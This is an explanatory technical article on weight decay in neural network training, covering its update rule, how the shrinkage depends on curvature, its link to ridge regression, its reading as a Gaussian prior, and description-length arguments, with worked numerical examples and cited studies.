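# Weight decay as a data-independent pull toward zero

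## What is weight decay, and why call it a pull that ignores the data?

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks and other statistical models. These models use adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output, and training changes the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. At each step, weight decay also multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one, which moves the weight a little closer to zero. People use it mainly because it tends to improve a model's results on examples outside the training set. The multiplication doesn't use the training examples, but a common argument holds that the examples determine where it has any real effect. A model with a single weight is enough to illustrate this argument.

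### A model with one weight

Let the model multiply its input x by a weight w, and let the training data consist of two examples. For x = 1 the right output is 4, and for x = 2 it is 3. No value of w gets both right, so training needs a measure of how wrong a given w is. That measure is the loss. A usual choice is half the average squared error,

L(w) = ½ × average of (wx − y)²,

where y is the right output, or label. The gradient of the loss is its slope, the rate at which L rises as w increases. For this model the slope is the average of x(wx − y), and with the two examples it comes to

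data gradient = 2.5 × (w − 2).

This slope is called the data gradient because it comes from the examples alone. Two numbers describe it completely. The 2 is the unregularised optimum c, the value of w where the slope is zero and the loss is lowest. The 2.5 is the curvature h, which measures how fast the gradient grows as w moves away from c. In this model h is the average of x², so a weight whose input is nearly always close to zero has very little curvature.

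Gradient descent lowers the loss by stepping against the slope: w ← w − η × data gradient. The learning rate η scales the step. At w = 1 the data gradient is −2.5, so with η = 0.1 one step takes the weight to 1.25. Further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 2.

### The update rule and its two forces

Weight decay puts a second term into the step:

w ← w − η(data gradient + λw).

The weight decay coefficient λ is a small positive number that the practitioner chooses. Collecting the terms in w gives the form that explains the name:

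w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × data gradient.

The *Weight Decay* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* derives this rule by adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)w², to the loss. The penalty's slope is λw, so under plain gradient descent, adding the penalty is equivalent to multiplying the weight by the shrinking factor at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that the two are not equivalent for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step. That paper uses λ for the whole fraction that a weight loses per step, which is ηλ in the notation above.

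In the earlier example, with λ = 0.1 and w = 1, the data gradient moves the weight up by 0.25 and the decay moves it down by 0.01, so it ends at 1.24. It helps to think of these as two forces. Krogh and Hertz (1991) do so explicitly in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, where they call the data gradient the "force term".

### In what sense the pull ignores the data

The term λw contains no x and no y. Changing the labels 4 and 3 can change the data gradient at w = 1, but the decay still subtracts 0.01. For a given λ, the pull is the same for two models that have the same weight, even if one is trained on medical records and the other on chess games.

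The weight itself is another matter, since earlier data gradients put it where it is. Hanson and Pratt, in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, a conference paper of 1988, made the dependence exact by solving the update rule for all steps at once. In the present notation, with g₁, g₂, … for the data gradients at successive steps and w₀ for the starting value, the weight after t steps is

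w_t = (1 − ηλ)^t w₀ − η × sum over i of (1 − ηλ)^(t−i) g_i.

The sum still includes every past update from the data, but each has shrunk by a factor that depends only on η, λ and the number of steps since. The data therefore determine the updates but not how quickly they fade. Hanson and Pratt thought this might be a defect, because the traces of old errors shrink along with everything else.

The data can also affect weight decay through the choice of λ. Rögnvaldsson (1998), in *A simple trick for estimating the weight decay parameter*, proposed setting λ from a first training run that stops before the model starts to fit noise. His estimate is the size of the gradient at that point divided by twice the size of the weights. Once λ is fixed, though, training examples can affect the term λw only by changing w.

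The target of the pull doesn't depend on the data either. It is zero by convention, which is sometimes a bad choice. For example, models usually add a constant, called a bias, to every output. A model that predicts temperatures in kelvin needs a large bias, and pulling it toward zero would lower every prediction without making the model any less sensitive to its inputs. Dive into Deep Learning advises leaving the bias out of the penalty.

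### A constant coefficient, not a constant force

Weight decay pulls each weight w toward zero by an amount proportional to the weight, λw, like the force of a spring. The pull on a weight of 10 is a thousand times the pull on a weight of 0.01. People sometimes describe this pull as constant, but only the coefficient λ and the fraction of the weight lost per step are constant.

A force of constant size does exist, and it comes from the L1 penalty, which adds λ|w| to the loss in place of (λ/2)w². The slope of |w| is 1 for any positive weight and −1 for any negative one, so the pull has size λ however small the weight gets. Hanson and Pratt discuss yet another penalty, an idea of the psychologist David Rumelhart, which has the form w²/(1 + w²) and hardly touches large weights. They wanted something of the sort because uniform decay takes the same fraction from a large weight as from a small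 one. With λ = 0.1 in front of each penalty, the pulls are:

| Weight w | L2 penalty: λw | L1 penalty: λ | Rumelhart's penalty: 2λw/(1 + w²)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

The L1 pull does not weaken as a weight shrinks, so it can bring the weight all the way to zero and hold it there, as long as the data gradient at zero is smaller than λ. The L2 pull fades as the weight shrinks and so leaves many small weights. This is why L1 can select a few inputs and discard the others, while weight decay cannot.

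### How fast a weight fades

Suppose the data gradient on some weight is zero and stays zero, perhaps because its input is zero in every example. Only the factor (1 − ηλ) then acts, and after t steps the weight is (1 − ηλ)^t times its starting value. For small ηλ this is very nearly e^(−ηλt), an exponential decay of the same kind as radioactive decay. The half-life is

ln 2 / (ηλ) steps.

With the illustrative values η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, ηλ is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the half-life is about 23,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of the weight remains. Under an L1 penalty with the same values, a weight of 2 would shrink by a fixed 0.00003 per step and reach zero after about 67,000 steps, while under weight decay it would still be at 0.27.

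The half-life shows whether decay had time to matter in an experiment. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network on the relationships in two family trees for *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, their *Nature* paper on the standard method of computing gradients in layered networks. They cut every weight by 0.2% after each weight change to make the weights easier to interpret. At that rate, a weight with no gradient halves in about 350 changes, so it would have ended the run of 1,500 changes at about 5% of its starting size.

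Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton (1986), in *Experiments on learning by back propagation*, used a much weaker decay, 0.001% per change, on a network that learned to tell apart noisy, speech-like signals. They wrote that the decay would eliminate "weights that are not doing any useful work", but it seems to have been too weak to do so in their run. At that rate, decay alone takes about 69,000 changes to halve a weight, and the run lasted 10,000, enough to shrink an idle weight by about a tenth. The decay would have been much stronger if it had also passed through their momentum term, which carries 99% of each weight change over into the next, but they describe the decay as a separate addition.

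### Where a weight comes to rest

When the data do act on a weight, training can settle at a value where the two forces cancel:

λw = −(data gradient).

Under weight decay, a nonzero weight can rest only where the data gradient has the opposite sign to the weight, which means that the data loss would still fall if the weight moved further from zero. Without this outward push from the data, decay would shrink the weight toward zero. In the running example, the two balance when 0.1w = −2.5(w − 2), so the weight rests at about 1.92, about 4% below its unregularised value of 2.

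Plaut and colleagues say that weights whose gradient is near zero will keep shrinking, which is correct only if the gradient stays near zero as the weight moves. In the example, the data gradient is also exactly zero at w = 2, even though the weight is useful there. Decay moves the weight slightly below 2, a data gradient appears, and at 1.92 that gradient is large enough to stop the decline. Curvature, the change in the gradient as the weight moves, keeps decay from shrinking a useful weight to zero. A truly idle weight has no curvature and its gradient is zero at every value of w, so nothing opposes the decay.

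At this balance, a weight's size is proportional to the data gradient on it, so both 1986 papers took size as a sign of how much the weight contributes. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, likewise treat decay as a way to prune with little computation, since weights that are not essential to the solution drift to zero and one can then delete them. Size is a fair guide only among weights whose inputs have similar scales. For example, expressing a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the input by 1,000 and divides the weight it needs by 1,000, without changing the usefulness of either.

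### From ridge regression to neural networks

The L2 penalty is older than its use in neural networks. The chemical engineer Arthur Hoerl suggested it in 1962 to fix a problem with least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear formula to data, which can give very large coefficients when the inputs are strongly correlated. In *Ridge Regression*, Hoerl and Kennard (1970) developed the idea by adding a small positive constant to the diagonal of the matrix that least squares has to invert, which has the same effect as penalising the sum of squared coefficients. They also proved that some positive constant always brings the estimates closer to the true coefficients, on average, than least squares does. The proof does not identify the best constant, because it depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown.

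Weight decay spread among neural network researchers before anyone analysed it. Loshchilov and Hutter take their decay rule from Hanson and Pratt, but Hanson and Pratt presented it as existing practice, most of it unpublished, and the two papers of 1986 had already used it. The usual motive in those years was a simpler or more readable network. Krogh and Hertz focused instead on performance on new examples. They proved why decay should help in linear networks, then tested it on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English text. Their network had about 8,400 weights, and they trained it on 400 to 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. Decay clearly reduced the squared error. It also reduced the share of wrong phonemes, though by a smaller proportion.

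### The claim

If we divide every number in the single-weight example's data by ten, an input of 0.1 should give 0.4 and an input of 0.2 should give 0.3. The unregularised optimum is still 2, but the curvature, an average of squared inputs, drops from 2.5 to 0.025, well below λ = 0.1. The weight now rests where 0.1w = −0.025(w − 2), which gives w = 0.4. For any given weight, the pull is the same as before, but decay now removes 80% of the weight instead of 4%.

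In a model with many weights, the data may poorly determine a combination of weights rather than any single one. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a linear model whose two inputs are readings from slightly noisy thermometers placed side by side. Weights of 1 and 1 produce almost the same predictions as weights of 501 and −499, because the readings are nearly equal and the large terms mostly cancel. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights well but barely constrain their difference. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount moves along a direction in weight space where the loss has very little curvature. The sum of squared weights is 2 for the first pair and 500,002 for the second, so even with a very small λ, the penalised loss is lower for the first pair. Hoerl and Kennard noted in 1970 that the more strongly the inputs overlap, the further one can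 move from the least-squares solution without fitting the data appreciably worse.

This leads to the claim to be tested, that weight decay matters only in weakly supported directions, where the curvature h is small compared with λ. In other directions, a small move from the optimum c toward zero creates a data gradient large enough to balance the decay. The arithmetic above confirms this for one weight trained by plain gradient descent with constant curvature until it converges, but large networks meet none of these conditions exactly.

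## Which directions does weight decay shrink, and by how much?

The balance point in the single-weight example follows from a general formula. Near the unregularised optimum c, the data gradient is h(w − c), where h is the curvature, and weight decay adds λw. The weight stops moving when the two sum to zero:

h(w − c) + λw = 0, so w = c × h/(h + λ).

Decay therefore keeps a fraction h/(h + λ) of c. The resting value is an average of c and zero, weighted by h and λ respectively, so half of c remains when h equals λ. The learning rate η doesn't appear because it affects only how fast the weight reaches its resting value.

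### From one weight to many directions

In a model with many weights, moving one weight usually changes the gradient on the others. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, records these effects: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient on weight i grows as weight j increases. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville work out the consequences in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*. They approximate the loss around its minimum w* by a quadratic bowl, whose gradient is H(w − w*). The balance then has the same form as before:

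H(w − w*) + λw = 0, so w = (H + λI)⁻¹Hw*,

where I is the identity matrix.

This equation mixes all the weights together, but it splits into separate equations along the eigenvectors of H. Moving along an eigenvector changes the data gradient only in that same direction. The change per unit moved is the eigenvalue h, which is the curvature in that direction. H is symmetric, so it has as many perpendicular eigenvectors as there are weights, and any weight vector is a sum of components along them. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Along each eigenvector the equation is therefore the one-weight equation, and decay multiplies that component of w* by its own h/(h + λ).

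Suppose the readings of the two thermometers from the previous section each have an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.99. The loss then has a curvature of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 in the direction that raises both weights together, and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. Suppose also that the data alone would give weights of 2 and 0, using only the first thermometer. These weights are the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1). With λ = 0.1, decay keeps 95% of the (1, 1) part and 9% of the (1, −1) part, so the weights end up at 1.04 and 0.86.

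The second weight has moved away from zero, although decay pulls every weight toward zero. As the first weight shrinks, the predictions become too low, and the data gradient raises the second weight to compensate. The whole vector still gets shorter, with its sum of squares falling from 4 to 1.83. In the limiting case, where two inputs are identical, ridge regression gives them identical coefficients (Hastie, 2020, *Ridge Regularization*).

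### What curvature measures

In linear regression with squared error, the loss is quadratic, so the formula is exact. The curvature along a direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it. If the inputs have mean zero, the directions are their principal components. Ridge regression shrinks the low-variance components more than the high-variance ones (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009, *Elements of Statistical Learning*).

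The inputs determine this curvature and therefore the fraction of c that survives, while the labels affect only c. *Regularization for Deep Learning* imprecisely describes the surviving directions as those in which the weights "contribute significantly to reducing the objective function". But moving a weight from zero to c lowers the training loss by ½hc², which depends on c as well as h. With λ = 0.1 as before, a direction with h = 0.01 and c = 100 lowers the loss by 50, and decay removes 91% of c. A direction with h = 10 and c = 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.05, and decay keeps 99% of c. The chapter also states that decay shrinks the weights on inputs that have a low covariance with the target, but by its own formula the fraction removed depends on the input's variance, not on that covariance.

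For neural networks, the bowl is an approximation that holds near the minimum. Decay moves a weight only slightly in a steep direction, so the approximation has a good chance of holding there. It is least reliable in flat directions, where decay has the largest effect, because the weight moves almost all the way from c to zero and the curvature can change a lot over that distance. The curvature h also depends on λ. The largest curvatures tend to rise during training, and *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) reports that weight decay consistently slows this rise.

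### Four directions

The table uses λ = 0.1 and four directions in which the weight would settle at c = 1 without decay. For each direction, it shows where the weight settles with decay, how hard decay pulls on it there, and how much higher the training loss is there than at c.

| Curvature h | Resting weight | Pull at rest, λw | Rise in training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.099 | 0.0005 |
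| 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.0041 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.0041 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resting weights are consistent with the claim that decay matters mainly where h is small compared with λ. The claim that it matters only there is harder to defend, because decay pulls hardest in the direction with h = 10, where the weight is still large. That pull removes only 1% of the weight, though. In the direction with h = 0.01, the pull at rest is eleven times weaker, but decay has removed 91% of the weight.

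Training loss gives another answer again. The displacement from c is cλ/(h + λ), so the loss rises by

½h × (λ/(h + λ))² × c².

This increase in training loss is zero when h = 0, since the loss doesn't depend on the weight, and close to zero when h is very large, since the weight barely moves. It peaks at h = λ, where it equals λc²/8, or 0.0125 in the example, three times the largest value in the table. The expression takes the same value at h and at λ²/h, so decay raises the training loss equally in the directions with h = 1 and h = 0.01, even though it keeps 91% of the first weight and 9% of the second. Decay moves weights most in flat directions, but it worsens the fit most where the curvature is near λ.

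### How long the shrinking takes

These are resting values, and a training run may end before the weights reach them. Under gradient descent, the distance between a weight and its resting value shrinks by a factor of 1 − η(h + λ) at each step, so weights settle quickly in steep directions, where h is large. In a completely flat direction h is zero, and the half-life is ln 2/(ηλ) steps, the same as for an idle weight.

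Suppose a model has trained without decay until every weight equals c = 1, and decay then starts with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01. In the first step, every weight shrinks by the same 0.1%, whatever its curvature, because the data gradient at c is zero. The weights start to shrink at different rates only as they move away from c and the data gradients grow.

| Curvature h | Steps to cover half the distance | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 5,000 steps |
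|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 63 | 0.939 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 630 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 693 | 0.905 | 0.007 |

After 100 steps, the weight in the flattest direction is only 9% smaller than the weight in the steepest. The strong selectivity of h/(h + λ) appears only after several multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps. Here 1/(ηλ) is 1,000 steps, and it can be longer than the whole run when η and λ are small.

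Weights that start near zero grow slowly toward their resting values in flat directions, even without decay, so stopping early also keeps the weights small in those directions.

### When shrinking flat directions helps

A weight below c fits the training data worse, so decay needs another justification. Krogh and Hertz gave one for linear networks with two results. In their setup, a "teacher" network with true weights u labels the training inputs, and a "student" network learns from those labels. The student's error on new inputs is proportional to the squared distance between its weights and u.

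When there are fewer examples than weights, there are always some directions in which the training inputs don't vary. The curvature in those directions is zero, so without decay the student's weight there keeps its arbitrary starting value. With any λ above zero, that weight decays to zero, and the student ends up with the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Krogh and Hertz describe this as suppressing "irrelevant components" and call the result the best one on average. The components are irrelevant to the training set, but the teacher may have a large weight in the same direction. Zero is the best guess on average if the teacher's weight is as likely to be positive as negative. A student without decay also ends up with zero weight in these directions if it starts from exactly zero.

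The other result concerns noisy labels. Let the noise have variance σ². In a direction with curvature h, the student's average squared error at rest is

(λ²u² + σ²h)/(h + λ)².

The term λ²u² comes from shrinking the true weight, and the term σ²h comes from fitting noise. Without decay the whole expression is σ²/h, which becomes enormous in flat directions, because a small change in the labels there moves the optimum c a long way. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best value,

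λ = σ²/u².

Because the curvature cancels out, the same λ is best for every direction if the true weights are about equally large in all of them. Krogh and Hertz sum the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, so their λ must be divided by the number of examples to match the convention used here.

With σ² = 0.1 and u = 1, the best λ is 0.1. It reduces the expected error from 0.0100 to 0.0099 for h = 10, from 0.100 to 0.091 for h = 1, and from 10 to 0.91 for h = 0.01. Nearly all of the benefit is in the flat direction. But too much decay does harm. With λ = 1, the error for h = 1 would be 0.275, almost three times as much as with no decay.

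Krogh and Hertz also assume that new inputs vary equally in all directions, even those in which the training inputs hardly vary. If new inputs instead resemble the training inputs, an error in one of these flat directions has little effect on predictions, so removing it helps less.

Dive into Deep Learning checks the directional part of the argument on synthetic data. The model has 200 weights, each with a true value of 0.1, and 300 training examples with noise of variance 1. The formula gives λ = 1/(300 × 0.1²) = 1/3. The curvatures range from 0.04 to 3.2, and about 54 of the 200 directions lie below λ. In one run, decay reduced the squared error of the weights in those 54 directions from 1.49 to 0.30, and in the other 146 from 0.52 to 0.40. So about nine tenths of the improvement came from roughly a quarter of the directions, and the rest came from directions that would be unaffected according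 to the claim.

Krogh and Hertz's 1991 NetTalk experiment is a weaker test of this point, although it used a real task. Their network read a window of seven letters and had 40 hidden units. They trained it for 300 passes through the training words with λ = 0.00008, and also tried 0.00005 and 0.0001, which gave basically the same error curves. This is expected from the formula, because doubling λ changes the fraction that decay keeps by at most 17 percentage points, and by much less in directions where h is far from λ. They measured only the total error, so the experiment shows that decay helped but not in which directions. Their theory for networks with hidden layers also rests on a linear approximation that holds only for small errors in the labels.

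### Weak support depends on the units

The curvature of a direction depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a model predicts delivery cost from distance, and the distances are around 0.1 kilometres. The average squared input is 0.01, so decay with λ = 0.1 keeps 9% of the weight. If we record the same distances in metres, the average squared input is 10,000, and decay keeps 99.999% of the weight. Without decay, the two models would make identical predictions. Multiplying an input by k multiplies its curvature by k² and divides c by k.

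Whether a direction is "weakly supported" therefore depends on both the data and the scale on which someone recorded them. The usual remedy, which Dive into Deep Learning recommends, is to standardise the inputs by shifting and rescaling each one to have mean zero and variance one. This removes the arbitrary effect of units on single inputs. It doesn't help with combinations of inputs, such as the difference between the two thermometers, which is as flat after standardising as before. Standardising the data also doesn't control the scale of the inputs to a neural network's later layers, which are the outputs of earlier layers and change during training.

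### Weak support is not uselessness

A model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. One input is 1 for the one patient in 1,000 who has a certain condition and 0 for everyone else. The condition adds 20 days to the stay. The curvature for this input's weight is the average squared input, 0.001. With λ = 0.1, decay keeps about 1% of the weight, so the model adds 0.2 days instead of 20, even though this is the most important input for predicting those patients' stays.

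The evidence for the 20 days may be very strong. If the data set grows from 1,000 patients to a million, the number with the condition grows from about 1 to about 1,000, enough to estimate its effect well. The curvature is still 0.001, because the loss is an average over patients. An input can therefore have low curvature because it is rare, even when its effect is well estimated. By Krogh and Hertz's formula, the best λ for an averaged loss falls in proportion to the number of examples. If λ instead stays fixed as the data grow, decay shrinks the weight by the same factor however strong the evidence becomes. Standardising the inputs would prevent most of this shrinkage, since it raises the curvature of every single input to 1. But if only one patient in the data has the condition, c reflects little more than chance variation in that patient's outcome, and after standardising, decay would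 still keep 91% of it.

Language models face the same problem with rare words. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models with between 270 million and 3 billion weights on film reviews, with different amounts of decay. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss per token (a word or a piece of one) from 0.051 to 0.068. With every token in the vocabulary weighted equally, however common, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. The loss rose mainly on tokens that occurred one to three times in the data and hardly changed on the most frequent ones. Accuracy fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%, so the models mostly still ranked the right token first but gave it a lower probability.

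This matches the hospital example, but it is not a clean test of h/(h + λ). Pinto and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step, so curvature does not determine the resting point in the same way. Their runs were also too short for decay to settle. Their learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell toward zero over 10,000 steps, so decay at λ = 1 would shrink a weight that received no gradient by only about a fifth. Adam-type optimisers can also underestimate rare tokens without weight decay. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) reports that in a small language model, Adam gave rare tokens about a fifteenth of the probability that their frequency warranted when its running estimate of gradient sizes had a short memory. With AdamW the figure was about a tenth, so the version with decay did slightly better. Pinto and colleagues varied λ under a single optimiser,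 so this bias can't easily explain the whole difference between their runs, but their results don't separate the two effects.

There is more direct evidence on what flat directions contain. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated the curvature of weight directions in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and deleted the flattest directions from parts of three layers. This is an edit to a finished model, but it resembles what decay would do at rest in directions where h is far below λ. They then compared the edited model with the original:

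| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact changed by a few points at most. Merullo and colleagues explain this the same way as the hospital example. A direction that only a few examples use can be very steep for those examples but is almost flat in the average over the whole data set.

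Flat directions also hold errors. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier after giving a tenth of its training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. Deleting flat directions cut the share of these labels that the model reproduced from 82% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. Average curvature is low for both rare facts and memorised mistakes, so decay shrinks both.

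## What prior belief does weight decay express?

In Krogh and Hertz's analysis, the best λ depends on the typical size of the true weights. Nobody knows that size in advance, so choosing λ involves guessing it. Bayesian statistics expresses such a guess as a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that is chosen before seeing any examples. The likelihood is the probability that a model with given weights assigns to the training labels. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, which is the distribution over the weights after seeing the examples, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Weight decay corresponds to a prior shaped like a bell curve centred on zero.

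### From a bell curve to a penalty

Suppose that a weight probably lies near zero, with a standard deviation of τ. The Gaussian prior for this belief is

p(w) ∝ exp(−w²/(2τ²)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the N examples are independent, the likelihood is the product of their separate probabilities, so the posterior is proportional to

p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(y_N | x_N, w) × exp(−w²/(2τ²)).

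The most probable weight is the one that maximises this product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The same weight therefore minimises

sum over i of [−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + w²/(2τ²).

The term −log p is the usual loss on one example. For a language model, it is the loss on one token. Dividing everything by N doesn't move the minimum, and it gives

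L(w) + w²/(2Nτ²),

where L is the average loss. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)w², so the two expressions match when

λ = 1/(Nτ²).

If the loss is squared error and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance σ², then −log p is the half squared error divided by σ², and the formula gains a factor of σ² to become λ = σ²/(Nτ²). This is Krogh and Hertz's best value for an averaged loss, with the prior variance τ² in place of the squared true weight. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), already described this reading of penalties as well known.

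### Why evidence overrides the prior

The prior is independent of the data because it contains no x or y and is fixed before the first example arrives. Each new example adds a factor to the likelihood, while the prior remains a single factor. When the loss is averaged over N examples, λ therefore has to fall as 1/N to express the same prior.

In the model with one weight and two examples, λ = 0.1 corresponds to τ² = 5 when σ² = 1. For Gaussians, the posterior precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the prior's precision, 1/τ² = 0.2, and the data's, Nh = 5. The posterior is centred on 1.92, the resting weight from before, with a standard deviation of 0.44. With twenty examples of the same kind and the same prior, the data would contribute 50 and the centre would move to 1.99.

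In the hospital example, λ is 0.1, there are 1,000 patients, and stays otherwise vary by about a day, so τ is 0.1 days. Under this prior, it is nearly certain that no input changes a stay by more than a few tenths of a day, so the model could keep little of a 20-day effect. If the prior stays the same and the data set grows to a million patients, λ falls to 0.0001 and the model keeps 91% of the 20 days. Keeping λ at 0.1 instead amounts to narrowing the prior as fast as the evidence against it accumulates. If the prior is fixed, enough data will outweigh it in every direction except those with exactly zero curvature.

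### From 50,000 images to ten trillion tokens

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, and a common weight decay setting for it is λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴. This gives Nλ = 25, so the implied prior has standard deviation τ = 1/√25 = 0.2. Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, puts the usual variance of the random starting weights in such networks at about 0.001, a standard deviation of about 0.03. The prior is about six times wider than that, which makes it a loose but sensible belief.

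For a language model trained on N = 10¹³ tokens with λ = 0.1, Nλ is 10¹² and the prior's standard deviation τ is 10⁻⁶. A typical weight of 0.01 is then 10,000 standard deviations from zero. A prior with τ = 0.02 would require λ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 400 million times smaller than 0.1. Nobody who sets λ = 0.1 believes that the weights are about a millionth in size, so the setting makes no sense as a belief.

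The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, run until the loss stops falling. Language models usually train with optimisers such as AdamW, which decouple the decay from the rescaled gradient step, so their λ isn't the coefficient of a penalty on the loss. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) treats decay in language models as equivalent to a Gaussian prior of equal width in every direction, and argues that the data determine the weights only in a small subspace and leave the rest to the prior. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, states that decoupled decay breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation. Musat is right that the equivalence fails, but the first paper's claim that the data barely constrain most directions doesn't depend on it.

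The qualitative prediction that decay matters less with more evidence holds in language models. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), models with a billion weights were trained on 96 billion tokens, either all new or one billion tokens repeated 96 times. When every token was new, a standard model that predicts text one token at a time gained nothing from decay and learned faster without it. When the tokens were repeated, removing decay severely worsened its loss on new text. The amount of training was the same, so the difference comes from the number of distinct examples. Removing decay did much less harm to diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly corrupted text, perhaps because the corruption differs on each pass.

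### How many weights the data determine

MacKay gave a meaning to the sum of the fractions h/(h + λ) over all directions. A fraction near 1 belongs to a direction where the data settle the weight, and a fraction near 0 to one where the prior does. The sum is the effective number of parameters, or in his words the "number of good parameter measurements". With λ = 0.1 and curvatures of 10, 1, 0.01 and 0, it is

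0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09 + 0 ≈ 2.

The model has four weights, but the data determine only about two of them. With λ = 0.001, this number rises to 2.9. It can't exceed 3, because one direction has zero curvature and adds nothing to it.

The effective number of weights, meaning those determined by the data and not the prior, matters because each of these weights also fits some of the noise in the data. If least squares fits k weights to N examples, the squared errors sum to (N − k)σ² on average, so dividing the sum by N underestimates the noise variance σ². MacKay showed that with a prior, one subtracts the effective number, not k, from N, because a weight that the prior holds at zero fits no noise.

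The effective number can also be used to estimate τ², by dividing the sum of squares of the fitted weights by it. If c = 1 in the four directions, the resting weights have a sum of squares of 1.82, and the estimate is 1.82/1.99 = 0.91. Dividing by 4 would give too low an estimate, because the weights in the flat directions are small only as a result of the prior. With σ² = 1 and eleven examples, λ = 0.1 corresponds to τ² = 0.91, which matches the estimate. With 1,000 examples, λ = 0.1 would correspond to τ² = 0.01, far below the estimate from the weights, and repeating the estimate with smaller values of λ leads to λ ≈ 0.001.

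Using the data to set λ looks like choosing the prior after seeing the data, and MacKay writes that this bothered him at first. His answer is that the real prior is a mixture over all values of λ, and that one should average the results over them. Using only the most probable λ is a good approximation when the data narrow λ to a small range. In his main example, a noisy curve fitted with 60 bump-shaped functions, the data determined the strength of the prior to within a factor of about two.

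### The cost of writing the weights down

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), derive weight decay without mentioning belief. They imagine a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and then its errors, so the receiver can reconstruct every correct output. The best network makes the whole message shortest. A more complicated network shortens the part of the message that describes the errors but lengthens the part that describes the weights.

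An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a value of probability p. If the sender and receiver agree on a Gaussian code of width τ and round all weights equally finely, a weight w takes (w²/(2τ²)) log₂ e bits plus a constant, where log₂ e ≈ 1.44. If the errors are also sent with a Gaussian code, the total length is a squared error plus an L2 penalty, up to scaling and constants. With τ = 0.2, a weight of 0.4 takes 2.9 more bits than a weight of zero, and a weight of 1 takes 18 more. With the language model's τ of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.01 would take 72 million more bits than a weight of zero, or about nine megabytes.

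Hinton and van Camp regard this code as crude because it sends every weight with the same precision, even where a rough value would do. They propose sending noisy weights instead. The sender draws a precise value at random from the posterior and transmits it. Once the receiver has the outputs, he can rerun the learning algorithm, recover the posterior, and work out which random bits the sender used for the draw. Those bits count as a refund. The net cost of a weight is then the distance between its posterior and the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the four directions, with c = 1, λ = 0.1, eleven examples and σ² = 1, their formula gives:

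| Curvature h | Fraction set by the data | Net cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weight that the data don't constrain costs nothing to send, because its posterior is the prior and the receiver already has that.

The L2 penalty ignores a weight's precision. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a tiny weight with many digits can hold a lot of information. Their code writes weights as fractions, so 0.1 (1/10) has a much shorter description than 0.02234 (1117/50,000), but its L2 penalty is twenty times larger. They took small recurrent networks that solved six language-like tasks, such as matching brackets, perfectly or nearly so, and let an evolutionary search modify them. With description length as the penalty, loss on new strings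 stayed within 2% of the optimum. With L2, it ended 1.4% to 21% above the optimum. But the search could also add units, which ordinary training can't do. When only the weights could change, the L2 networks were at most 1.2% above the optimum on the three simplest tasks, so most of the excess loss on those tasks came from growth in the architecture.

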